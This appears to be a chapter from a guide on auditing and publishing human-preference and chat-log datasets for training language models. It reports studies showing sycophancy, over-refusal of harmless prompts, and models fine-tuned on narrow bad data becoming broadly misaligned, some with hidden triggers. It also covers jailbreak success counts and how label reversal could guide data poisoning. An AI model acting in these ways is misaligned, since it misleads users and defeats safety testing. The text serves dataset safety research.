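Reading 4,200 replies shows how good they are, but not which traits won people's votes. Researchers can test whether a suspected trait, such as length, influenced the votes, but they will miss any trait they didn't think of. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that finds these traits automatically and applies it to seven preference datasets, after removing questions with one correct answer, such as mathematics.

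1. **Embed the difference.** An embedding model turns each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting reply B's list from reply A's describes how the two differ.
2. **Learn a few features.** A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild these differences from only 32 features, using about four of them for each pair. A feature has a positive value if reply A shows more of some trait and a negative value if reply B does.
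3. **Describe each feature in words.** A language model reads five pairs with high values for a feature and suggests what they have in common, such as "refuses user's request". A second model, which sees only this description, marks which reply shows the trait more in 300 other pairs. The researchers keep the description if the marks correlate reliably with the feature's values.
4. **Compare the features with people's choices.** A logistic regression estimates how each feature changes the chance that people choose reply A:

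Pr(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and β measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice between replies of the same length. Refusals are usually short, so without ℓ in the formula, refusing could look unpopular only because people like long answers.

The first three steps don't use the labels, so before paying annotators, a project can use them to check that its replies differ in ways worth asking about. If no two replies in a dataset differ in honesty, for example, votes on them can't teach a model to be honest. The PRISM replies, which come from 21 models, often differ in whether the assistant engages with a topic such as abortion. The Community Alignment replies, which one model wrote to represent different values, differ more in content.

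The features capture only part of what people respond to. On average, a model using only the features achieves 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. The share is 93% for Chatbot Arena but only 30% for HH, so the method explains HH much less completely. The effects are also correlations. Movva and colleagues acknowledge that a feature may not be the reason someone chose a response, although a model trained on the labels can still learn it.

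Some evidence suggests that the features reflect annotators' actual reasons, at least in Community Alignment, where some annotators wrote down why they chose a reply. A language model matched 60% of these explanations to at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

### How much do Arena voters dislike refusals?

Refusal had the largest effect of any feature in the Chatbot Arena data. With length held constant, replies that refused had a win rate 31 points lower than replies that did not. HH workers showed the opposite preference on violent or illegal requests, where replies that complied had a win rate 14 points lower than replies that refused.

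The 31 points are easy to misread. The figure compares reply A's win rate when A is the one refusing with its win rate when B is. If a refusing reply wins a share p of the votes, its rival wins 1 − p, so

p − (1 − p) = −0.31, which gives p ≈ 0.345.

Excluding ties, a refusal wins about one vote in three. By the same calculation, refusals in HH win about 57% of the time.

In *EVALTREE*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a program that sorts a benchmark's prompts into a tree of increasingly specific skills, then used the Arena votes to rank 64 models on each branch. On a branch about ethical and inclusive communication, two weak models, Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, ranked well above GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Many of the prompts there were toxic requests, and voters had favoured the models that complied.

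To measure this, the researchers took all the pairs in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged one reply as toxic and not the other. Voters preferred the toxic reply in 50.89% of these pairs and either preferred it or called a tie in 71.98%, so they preferred the other reply in only 28.02%. On the ethics branch, the toxic reply won 86.84% of the pairs and won or tied 97.37%. These percentages match 33 and 37 out of 38, so the branch may contain only 38 such pairs.

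*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this, but its scores partly depend on how often a trait comes up. It used a language model to compare the replies in 10,000 Arena conversations on a fixed list of traits, and refusing scored only −0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The score multiplies how strongly votes follow a trait by the share of pairs in which the replies differ on it, so a rare trait scores near zero even if voters strongly dislike it.

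The feature that Movva and colleagues labelled as refusal was active in 16% of their Arena pairs. Multiplying −0.31 by 0.16 gives −0.05, the score that Findeis and colleagues report. The three results can be put on one scale:

| Study | Reported figure | Pairs it covers | Votes won by the refusing or non-toxic reply, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movva and colleagues | −31 points | pairs that differ in refusal | 34.5% |
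| Zeng and colleagues | 50.89% for the toxic reply | pairs with exactly one flagged reply | 35.5% |
| Findeis and colleagues | −0.05 | all pairs, most without a refusal | about 34%, if 16% of pairs differ in refusal |

The match is partly luck, because the studies used different samples and counted different things. A vote against a polite refusal to discuss medicine counts in the first row but usually not in the second. OpenAI's tool also flags explicit fiction and can miss calm instructions for a crime. Still, three methods give similar results. When only one of the two replies refuses, Arena voters choose the other about twice as often.

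Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found no such dislike of refusals in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. These logs have no votes, so they treated the user's next message, such as "Great job!" or a complaint, as feedback. From each dataset they took 1,000 replies that drew praise, 1,000 that drew complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. Refusals made up about 2.5% of the replies in LMSYS-Chat-1M and under 1% in WildChat, and the rate did not vary meaningfully with the type of feedback.

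This is weak evidence that users don't mind refusals. Refusals made up 2.5% of each sample, or only about 25. The model that detected feedback missed nearly two thirds of it in a test on whole conversations, and about 39% of its detections were wrong. Users who receive a refusal may also leave without giving feedback. Liu and colleagues read some of the conversations and found users praising models for answering improper requests, sometimes to encourage a jailbroken model to continue. A developer who treats all praise as a good sign would reward those answers.

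A publisher should report the frequency and the strength of a preference separately. The frequency shows how much of the dataset a problem affects, while the strength shows what a reward model will learn about refusals, because the few pairs that contain a refusal are nearly all it has to learn from.

### Reversing labels

Movva and colleagues tested whether they could correct the Arena votes. They trained a small reward model on two public releases, which had about 100,000 and 140,000 votes before filtering. The model learned to favour unsafe replies. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a standard test, it chose the right reply 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

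They then found the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest, reversed the labels on up to 1,000 of them, and trained the model again. Its safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while its accuracy on everything else, including mathematics and following instructions, stayed within the margin of error. So a very small share of the labels caused most of the damage to safety accuracy, although the corrected model still got more than half the safety questions wrong. Someone trying to poison a dataset could presumably use the same method to find the few labels whose reversal would do the most harm.

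The reversals also changed the ranking of chatbots. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points, enough to raise its expected win rate against an equally rated model from 50% to about 66%.

Should anyone change a visitor's vote like this, when the visitor honestly said which reply was better? Deleting votes cast to rig the ranking is different, because those votes never expressed an honest preference.

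The best argument for reversing a label is that the voter was choosing a reply for themselves, while developers are choosing a policy for everyone. Someone who wants an obscene story can sincerely prefer the model that writes it. They never agreed to decide how an assistant should respond when a stranger asks for help with poisoning someone, but a reward model may generalise from one request to the other. Developers are responsible for what the finished assistant does, so they can't leave that decision to website visitors.

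But a reversed label falsely records that a person preferred a refusal they rejected. If a developer reverses enough labels and still calls the result human feedback, the public can't tell which of the assistant's behaviors came from people's preferences and which from company policy. This is close to Bai and colleagues' complaint that private firms decide in secret how assistants should behave.

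The feature is also a crude guide to which votes to reverse. In one example from Movva and colleagues, the prompt requests an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash and hints that she ate the other passengers. One model wrote it as dark comedy, and the other refused because it "involves implied harmful acts". The voter preferred the comedy, and many people would agree. Reversing that label teaches a model to refuse ordinary fiction, and the HH experiment shows how far a model can go in that direction. RewardBench 2 accuracy alone cannot rule this out, so a developer should also run XSTest's safe prompts before and after the change.

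A reasonable policy is that developers may overrule votes when they train their own models, but publishers should leave the original votes in the dataset. The publisher can add a separate field showing whether reviewers found each reply acceptable, which rule they applied and when. Developers can then reverse a pair's label, drop the pair or keep it unchanged. When both replies are bad, dropping the pair is the only sensible choice, because either label would reward a bad reply. Anyone who recalculates a leaderboard after reversing or dropping votes should give it a different name, since it no longer shows what voters preferred.

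People should read the pairs before anyone reverses their labels. At two minutes per pair, one person could read 1,000 in about 33 hours, which is manageable for any project that can train a reward model.

### Formatting, confidence and flattery

Refusals are rare, but nearly every pair of replies differs in style. On Chatbot Arena, headings, lists and bold text raised the win rate by 19 points. Findeis and colleagues also found that structured formatting (0.17) and length (0.16) predicted votes better than any other trait they tested, including factual correctness (0.11).

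Developers seem to have noticed what voters reward. In spring 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Chatbot Arena, different from the one it released to the public. The Chatbot Arena team later released replies from the Arena version, and Findeis and colleagues ran the public version on the same prompts to compare the two. The Arena version was almost always the more verbose (0.97) and the more enthusiastic (0.95). It had the length and formatting that voters reward, though this doesn't prove that Meta tuned it to win votes.

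Expert annotators show this preference slightly less. In the MultiPref dataset, where several kinds of annotator judged the same replies, the score for length was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing human annotators with a language model would therefore slightly increase the bias.

Formatting is also the trait on which individuals differ most in Community Alignment. Using prose instead of lists lowered a response's win rate by 48 points, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer prose. An assistant trained with a single reward model would still give those people lists. Letting users choose the format would be an easy and fairly harmless fix, unlike tailoring factual claims to their preferences.

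**Overconfidence** is more dangerous, because a confident wrong answer is harder to notice than an ugly one. Cautious or noncommittal wording lowered the win rate by 21 points on Arena, and expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points in HH. People may be penalising vague answers to questions that have clear ones, but a reward model can learn to penalise even justified doubt. PRISM is more balanced, since its participants disliked both definitive opinions (−8 points) and refusals to express any opinion (−14 points) on controversial topics.

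The HH result seems inconsistent with the audit, in which many of the preferred replies were confused or evasive. This is probably because the helpful subset makes up about 73% of the dataset, and its annotators wanted direct answers. In the red-team subset, annotators often preferred a confused reply to a harmful one. Averaging over both subsets hides this difference, so an auditor should analyse each one separately.

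**Flattery**, which researchers usually call sycophancy, means praising users or agreeing with them because they will like it. Preference labels can easily reward it, since the person who judges a reply is often the person it flatters. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with them excessively.

The evidence from the labels themselves is less clear. Community Alignment annotators favoured optimistic replies that left out criticism (+12 points), while Reddit users favoured replies with a critical stance. HH workers preferred substantive advice to brief, enthusiastic affirmation (+6), and general affirmation and good wishes had no effect. These results mostly concern tone. The more harmful kind of flattery is agreeing with a user who is wrong. Movva and colleagues' method is poorly suited to finding it because their features come from the replies alone,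 and whether a reply agrees with the user depends on what the user said.

A publisher can check directly whether the labels reward agreement with the user. Reviewers collect pairs in which the user states a belief and only one reply agrees with it, then record whether the belief is true. If the agreeing reply wins 80% of the time when the user is right and 60% when the user is wrong, annotators are rewarding agreement itself, because replies that correct a mistaken user lose most of the comparisons.

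Some traits win or lose votes only because of how a project generated its replies. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a reply's win rate by 34 points. The replies had to express different values, so people who wanted an outfit for a formal event received advice on renting clothes to reduce waste, and they reasonably chose something else. The annotators weren't hostile to the environment, and three quarters of them described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could learn from these votes to mark down sustainability even when the user asks about it. Because this way of varying replies makes some of them irrelevant, a project that copies it should remove replies that don't answer the question before collecting votes.

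### Mixing datasets that disagree

Developers often combine preference datasets to get more data. Movva and colleagues had one language model annotate 10,000 response pairs from each of five such datasets for the same 12 traits. Preferences in Reddit and Chatbot Arena were often the opposite of those in HH, PRISM and Community Alignment. For instance, flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred in Reddit and Arena but less likely in HH.

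When datasets disagree about refusals, their relative sizes can determine the assistant's refusal policy. Refusals win about 57% of the relevant votes in HH and 34.5% in Arena. In a mixture of the two, refusals win about 51% of the votes if HH supplies three quarters of the refusal pairs, and 40% if Arena does. A developer who adds another batch of Arena votes to improve the assistant's writing could unintentionally change how it responds to dangerous requests.

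That calculation assumes the reward model can't tell the datasets apart, but it often could, because HH attacks are short and blunt, while Arena prompts include long roleplays. The model might then learn to reward refusing a request written in one style and complying with the same request in the other, which someone writing a jailbreak could exploit. Nobody has measured how often this happens with these datasets, and Movva and colleagues raise the conflict only as a risk.

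Developers can avoid the problem by comparing the datasets on the traits they care about before combining them. If the labels in two datasets favor different refusal behavior, developers can take refusal pairs only from the dataset that fits their intended policy and use both for everything else.

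## Testing models trained on the data

Reading a dataset isn't enough to tell what a model will learn from it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, wrote ten conversations in which the assistant takes on an "absolutely obedient" persona and carries out harmless requests, such as writing something funny about cats. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them. Before being trained on these conversations, GPT-3.5 Turbo never gave the most harmful kind of answer to the researchers' forbidden requests, even when told to adopt the persona. Afterward, it did so 87% of the time.

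A dataset full of vile requests may teach a model to decline them. To find out whether it does, someone has to train a model on the data and test it.

### Training with and without the suspect part

Suppose reviewers suspect 20,000 conversations in a dataset of 200,000. The publisher trains the same starting model on three versions of the data:

1. all 200,000 conversations
2. the 180,000 that remain without the suspect ones
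3. 180,000 that remain after a random cut of 20,000

The random cut shows how much of any change comes from having less data. If the second model is safer than the third, the suspect conversations were making the model less safe, and if it is less safe, the model was learning from them what to decline. Without a random cut, it is hard to tell whether a change comes from the content removed or from the smaller dataset, as in the HH experiment that removed prompts with identity terms.

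The three models need the same training settings, number of training steps and system prompt (the instructions placed before a conversation). In tests by Qi and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo without further training gave the most harmful kind of answer 1.8% of the time with one system prompt and 5.5% with another.

The best starting model depends on what the test is meant to find out. Fine-tuning a model without safety training shows what the dataset teaches by itself, while fine-tuning a safety-trained model shows whether the dataset undoes that training. People who download a dataset will probably use both kinds of model, so its publisher should test both if it has the resources.

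Each trained model then needs four measurements:

- **Harmful compliance:** how often it carries out harmful requests.
- **Refusal of harmless requests:** how often it declines safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in XSTest.
- **Bias:** whether refusals or the quality of answers change when only the group named in a prompt changes.
- **General ability:** whether it still answers ordinary questions well. A model that has become useless can look safe.

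Standard exams are not enough to test the quality of a model's advice. In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) trained models on bad medical advice mixed with ordinary chats, and in some versions deleted or corrected part of the bad advice. The models' scores on medical exams stayed within one point of the starting model's, while the judged quality of their advice varied by more than 50 points.

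Researchers usually have a language model judge the answers, and the choice of judge can affect the conclusion. In one of Epifano's comparisons, one judge's scores showed a small but reliable improvement and two other judges' scores did not. A publisher should use at least two judges and have people read a sample of the answers.

### How many prompts and how many runs

Suppose the model trained on the random cut correctly refuses 90% of harmful requests, and the publisher wants to notice if another version refuses only 85%. The usual formula for the number of prompts per model is

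n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85,

n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680.

Smaller tests can detect only larger falls:

| Harmful prompts per model | Fall from 90% that the test has an 80% chance of detecting |
|---|---|
| 200, as in XSTest | to about 80% |
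| 330, as in the test by Qi and colleagues | to about 82.5% |
| 680 | to 85% |
| 3,800 | to 88% |

The formula assumes that each model gets different prompts. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces the number of prompts needed, because the publisher can compare the two answers to each one. If the first model alone refuses 7% of the prompts and the second alone refuses 2%, about 280 prompts are enough. Collecting 25 answers to each prompt is no substitute for more prompts, because it mostly measures the same few requests more precisely.

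Making two comparisons on each of four measurements gives eight tests. If the tests were independent and nothing had changed, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% significance level would be 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. The publisher should therefore choose the main comparison before training, as Epifano did.

Testing a model on more prompts measures that model more precisely, but it can't show whether another model trained on the same data would behave the same way, because the order of the training examples and some of the initial weights are random. If the refusal rates of models trained on identical data have a standard deviation of three points, the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 ≈ 4.2 points, so a five-point fall could easily be due to chance. Training six models on each version of the data and comparing their averages lowers the standard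 deviation of the difference to 1.7 points, and training twelve lowers it to 1.2.

*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) trained twelve models for each version of its data, while Epifano usually trained three. In one experiment with financial advice, three runs were enough to show that correcting bad examples lowered the rate of misaligned answers more than deleting them did, but the size of the difference was uncertain (14.9 points, 95% confidence interval 3.4 to 26.4). The models trained on randomly cut data should also use different cuts, in case one happens to remove something important.

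### Safety loss after harmless training

Qi and colleagues trained two 2023 chat models on small sets of harmful examples and on ordinary instruction data. They gave the models 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's rules prohibited, and GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5, before and after training.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
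|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (about 52,000 model-written instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (about 15,000 prompts written by people) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The harmful examples came from Anthropic's red-team conversations, an open feedback dataset. The researchers checked by hand that every example was harmful, trained the model on each one five times and used a system prompt telling it to always follow instructions. The experiment therefore shows what an attacker can do with a few of the worst conversations, but it can't be used to predict the effect of training on the whole dataset.

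The results for Alpaca and Dolly matter more to an honest publisher, because both datasets are meant to be harmless. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that practice in being helpful may have made them less cautious. When Llama-2 was trained on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse, so the training settings caused some of the damage.

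A publisher who compares a trained model only with its starting model could therefore blame a few toxic conversations for a loss that any fine-tuning would have caused. The random cut prevents this mistake. The loss was also consistently greater for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for others, so the test prompts should cover many kinds of harm.

These exact rates say little about current models, which have different safety training. The need for a fair comparison hasn't changed.

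### Narrow bad data can change behaviour broadly

Training can also make a model give harmful answers that nobody asked for. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes training GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. For example, it suggested a hitman to someone who was tired of their husband, and wrote that AI should enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

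A test of whether a model complies with harmful requests could miss a broadly malicious model, because these models usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models trained to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly malicious. The publisher therefore needs a fifth measurement, of how the model answers open questions about ordinary problems, opinions and wishes.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, tried different doses, keeping each dataset at 6,000 examples. The main results from these and later experiments are:

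| Study | Model | Bad training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | 6,000 examples of insecure code | about 20% |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | insecure code | about 50% |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 25% subtly wrong health advice, 75% correct | mild misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75% insecure code, 25% secure | mild misalignment |
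| Paulo and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B | 5,900 examples of bad career advice | about 45% |
| Epifano | Qwen2.5-14B | 6,849 examples of bad medical advice, with as many ordinary chats | 28.5% |

The rates are not comparable between studies because the studies used different questions and judges. The doses of bad data are not safe limits either. At 5% bad data, Wang and colleagues' models passed the misalignment test, but an internal feature linked to toxic characters had already become more active.

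Researchers created all the bad data in this table for their experiments, mostly by asking a language model to write wrong or insecure answers. Open feedback datasets also contain bad answers, but seldom thousands with the same deliberate fault. Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on real human writing, including faulty code and wrong answers to mathematics questions. After they excluded models that had become incoherent, under 1% of answers were misaligned. Training on bad human data gave only slightly and inconsistently worse results than training on good human data.

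This is fairly reassuring for OpenAssistant, where people wrote most of the replies. It is weaker evidence about HH and the chat logs, where models wrote the replies. Those models weren't told to give wrong answers, so the danger is probably lower than in the purpose-built experiments. None of these studies trained a model on the original replies in an open feedback dataset and then tested it for emergent misalignment.

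### Passing the usual tests

Mixing bad examples with harmless text can hide the misalignment they cause. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary chats made from prompts in the helpful half of HH and new answers from GPT-4.1. Even when 90% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the usual test questions, and GPT-4.1 to no more than about 2%.

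The researchers then repeated the questions with a system prompt that asked for answers in a code template. When only 20% of the training data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time.

The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After training on this data, GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

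Later training on good data may also only hide the problem. Wang and colleagues found that a few hundred correct examples almost completely removed misaligned answers from a model trained on insecure code. But Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on up to 10,000 good chats and could still bring back the misaligned behaviour with prompts that looked like code.

A publisher should therefore write test prompts in the style of the suspect conversations. If those conversations are long roleplays, the test should include harmless and harmful requests inside new roleplays. If they are all in Russian, a test in English could miss what the model learned. These tests won't find a secret trigger that a poisoner planted unless someone has already noticed it in the data.

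### Delete, correct or keep?

Evidence suggests that deleting harmful examples after a bad test result often helps less than people expect, and sometimes makes things worse.

Paulo and colleagues tested several ways of removing a fifth of their dataset of bad career advice. They estimated how much each example pushed the model towards misaligned answers by comparing the weight changes the example would cause with those the misaligned answers would cause. The model trained on the full dataset had a misalignment rate of about 45%, and removing a random fifth barely changed it. Removing the examples with the most estimated influence lowered the rate to about 40%, while removing those with the least raised it to almost 55%. Removing the fifth that a safety classifier scored as most harmful made no significant difference.

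This was a hard test for the classifier, because every example was bad. When half of the examples were good advice, the classifier separated good from bad almost perfectly, and removing examples by its scores changed the misalignment rate much more. Classifiers should therefore be more useful on real datasets, which also mix good and bad examples. The most influential examples also differed between models, so a publisher can't produce a single list of rows to delete for every model.

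Epifano compared deleting bad medical answers with correcting them. Training on the original data led to misaligned answers 28.5% of the time. Epifano used another language model to correct some of the bad answers in one copy of the data, and deleted the same rows from a second copy.

| Share of bad answers changed | After deletion | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

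Part of this advantage arises because correcting bad answers lowers their share of the data more than deleting the same number, which also shrinks the dataset. Bad answers made up half of the original data. Deleting a quarter of them reduces their share to 43%, while correcting a quarter reduces it to 37.5%. But this can't explain all of the advantage, because deleting half of the bad answers reduces their share to 33%, and the resulting model was still worse than the one trained with a quarter corrected.

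In another test, Epifano deleted a quarter of the bad answers and added the same number of correct answers to new medical questions. Across six runs, this achieved roughly two fifths of the benefit of correction, which suggests that good examples on the same subject help, and that good answers to the original questions help more. The model's medical advice also scored 12.9 points out of 100 higher after correction than after deletion. Correction also did better than deletion with a second model and with financial advice, but one researcher ran all these tests, using purpose-built data.

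Qi and colleagues had earlier found that including safe responses to harmful requests in the training data can reduce the damage done by harmful examples. Adding 100 safe responses to 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers from 91.8% to 23.0%, still far above the original 1.8%. With the Alpaca dataset, adding 500 safe examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 did no better.

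Epifano summarises some evidence from more realistic data. Lee and colleagues filtered the fine-tuning data of OLMo 3, an open model, by removing the documents that seemed most responsible for seven behaviours. For six of the seven, this worked no better than removing random documents. Xiao and Aranguri found that reversing the labels of the worst pairs in preference data for an earlier OLMo model reduced a harmful behaviour more than deleting the pairs, but only at the largest of the three amounts they tried. Maini and colleagues found that rephrasing unsafe text in pretraining data made a model harder to attack than filtering the text out did.

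None of this is a reason to train on harmful replies as they are. It is a reason to look at the reply before deleting a whole conversation:

- If a harmful request received a good refusal, the conversation is useful for training. A filter that deletes every conversation with a flagged user message will remove it.
- If the reply was harmful or wrong, a developer can keep the request and write a better reply. The new reply needs a label saying who or what wrote it, and people should check a sample, since 14 of Epifano's 1,712 corrections were still bad.
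- If the text itself is dangerous or exposes someone, as with weapon instructions or a home address, the publisher should remove it whatever its effect on training.

Corrections also invalidate preference labels. If someone rewrites the worse of two replies, nobody has compared the new version with the other reply. The publisher should either collect a new vote or offer the corrected reply only for supervised fine-tuning.

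### What the dataset makers tested

Kilcher and colleagues trained several models on OpenAssistant and mostly tested their abilities. They report that these models consistently beat their starting models on standard tests of language understanding, but the results in their table are less clear. Falcon-40B improved from 72.3 to 74.0, while Pythia-12B stayed at 60.3. For LLaMA, they compared a 30-billion-parameter model trained on OpenAssistant with a 65-billion-parameter model that wasn't. The smaller model scored slightly higher despite its size, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data. They also trained one of the Falcon models on five other datasets.

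Kilcher and colleagues also gave one OpenAssistant model a set of political-orientation tests, asking each question several times and taking the most common answer. The model seemed more politically balanced and varied than ChatGPT, though they stress that this result is very preliminary. The comparison can't isolate the dataset's effect, because the two models differ in much more than this training data. Political balance on a questionnaire also doesn't show whether a model treats different groups equally well.

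The paper does not report how often the models complied with harmful requests or refused harmless ones. It was therefore sensible to advise people to use the models only in academic research and to investigate their safety before any other use, but this advice also left the most important safety tests to others.

Zhao and colleagues tested WildLlama, the small assistant they trained on WildChat, mainly on writing, reasoning, coding and similar skills. GPT-4 graded its answers, which averaged 6.35 out of 10, compared with 6.26 for Meta's chat version of the same Llama-2 model. In direct comparisons, WildLlama lost to Meta's version more often than it won, perhaps because it was not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The researchers report no safety test of WildLlama.

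That is a significant gap because WildChat contains many successful jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues list seven common jailbreak prompts, how often each appears and how often a classifier flagged the reply, which works out to about 5,100 flagged replies to these prompts alone. Most are probably erotica, which is less dangerous than help with a crime, but supervised fine-tuning on the raw logs still trains a model to comply with jailbreaks.

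Someone could still run the missing test by training a current open-weight model on WildChat, on WildChat without those 5,100 or so conversations, and on WildChat with the same number of conversations removed at random, with at least six runs of each. They would then give every model about 680 new harmful requests, first in plain words and then inside the jailbreak prompts, along with harmless requests in both forms. If only the jailbreak versions produced more harmful answers, testing with plain requests alone would have made the dataset look safe when it wasn't.

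## Deciding what to publish, for whom and with what documentation

After screening and test training, a publisher knows roughly what is wrong with a dataset and has to decide who gets which parts of it. A publisher can open up a restricted dataset later but can't take back a public one, so anything doubtful should start out restricted.

### Delete, tag, separate or withhold

Deleting everything a classifier flags is the simplest choice, but it leaves in whatever the classifier missed and removes useful conversations, such as those in which the assistant refused well. A researcher who sees only the cleaned file could also conclude that hardly anyone asks chatbots for anything harmful. A publisher who deletes conversations should at least report how many, in which categories and by what rule.

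Zheng and colleagues kept the unsafe conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and tagged every message with the output of OpenAI's moderation tool. A developer can exclude flagged messages with a line of code. But the tags protect only the people who use them, and they also make the worst material easier to find.

WildChat's publishers moved the conversations they had flagged as toxic into a separate "Full" version. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) used this version to study how people write stories. They thank one of WildChat's creators for help with access, so it is presumably not an open download. They also found many erotic and explicit prompts in the part labelled non-toxic. A split made by a classifier misses whatever the classifier misses, so the page for the open part shouldn't describe it as safe.

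Kilcher and colleagues divided the OpenAssistant data according to moderators' decisions, releasing separate files for all opening prompts, completed conversation trees, all trees, and messages filtered out as spam. OpenAssistant's *Open Assistant Conversations Dataset Release 2*, the page for a larger version with messages up to November 2023, offers similar files. Outsiders can check the moderators' work using its file of 19,296 rejected messages.

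That file has a serious privacy weakness. Moderators could delete messages for containing personal information, and the page says the file contains messages that were deleted or failed review. The message format also includes a field for the personal-information tag. Unless the project took such messages out separately, it has published private details that its own moderators removed, with a label that makes them easy to find. A publisher who wants to share rejected messages should restrict access to them and leave out the ones with personal details.

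Withholding the text altogether is right when the risk is high and few people need it. The publisher can still release counts, or run other researchers' code on the data and return only the results.

| Dataset | What happened to harmful text | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, release 2 | rejected messages in a separate public file | Apache 2.0, which allows almost any use |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | kept, with moderation output for each message | its own licence agreement |
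| WildChat-4.8M | 1.54 million flagged conversations only in the Full version | ODC-By, which allows any use with credit |
| ShareChat | some offensive and toxic content kept | CC BY-NC 4.0, research only, no attempts to identify people |
| sharetrawl | kept | access on request, no redistribution, deletion when notified |

### What licences and gates can do

WildChat's terms have become looser. It was first released under an ImpACT licence, one of a family of licences that restrict how people may use the data. *How You Ask Shapes What You Get* (2026), a study that draws on three of these datasets, lists WildChat under ODC-By, and *Adopt ≠ Adapt* lists the 4.8-million version under the same licence. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the non-profit that hosts WildChat, also moved Dolma, its general training text collection, to ODC-By. Ai2 explains in *Making a switch* that researchers had used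 Dolma in unexpected ways, and cites their feedback.

Simple terms help honest users combine datasets without needing a lawyer. The ODC-By license covers rights in the database as a whole but doesn't settle the privacy rights of people in individual conversations. The terms for the data and for models trained on it can also conflict. For example, Ai2 restricts WildLlama, its chatbot trained on WildChat, to research, but anyone can train a similar model on the same data and sell access to it.

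Some publishers only ask people not to misuse their data. *PatchBench* (2026), a set of harmful prompts for safety research, names misuse as its main ethical risk and discourages people from training models to comply with the prompts. This request is easy to make, but someone who wants a harmful model will ignore it.

Gating access won't stop a determined attacker either, because people can lie on a form. Its main benefit is that the publisher knows who has a copy and can ask them to delete data. The licence for LMSYS-Chat-1M bars users from passing the data on or trying to identify people, and lets the publisher order them to delete their copies. *sharetrawl* has similar rules on redistribution and deletion.

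One publisher's rules don't bind another who collects the same conversations independently. About 31% of the links in sharetrawl came from ShareChat's list. Yan and colleagues redacted personal details from ShareChat's text, but a project that visits the original pages can collect the text again and make different choices.

### Misuse against research value

Publishing unsafe conversations has had real benefits. Besides training their moderation model on them, Zheng and colleagues built a safety test from 50 jailbreak conversations, taking the top five attempts on each of ten models. They gave the prompts to six models and counted a jailbreak as successful if OpenAI's tool flagged the reply:

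| Model | Successful jailbreaks out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 8 |
| Claude 2 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17 |
| GPT-4 | 17 |
| Vicuna-13B | 33 |
| Alpaca-13B | 37 |

The test clearly separates the models with safety training from Vicuna and Alpaca. It can't rank the safer models reliably, since they are at most nine conversations apart and the moderation tool misses some harmful replies. Still, it uses attacks that people had really tried, which a researcher inventing prompts might not think of.

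Neither project needed the whole dataset to be public. The moderation model was trained on about 5,000 flagged messages, and the safety test used 50 conversations. The people who built the model and the test also ran the website, so they would have had the data anyway. This weakens the case for releasing the whole dataset publicly, because approved researchers could do similar work under controlled access.

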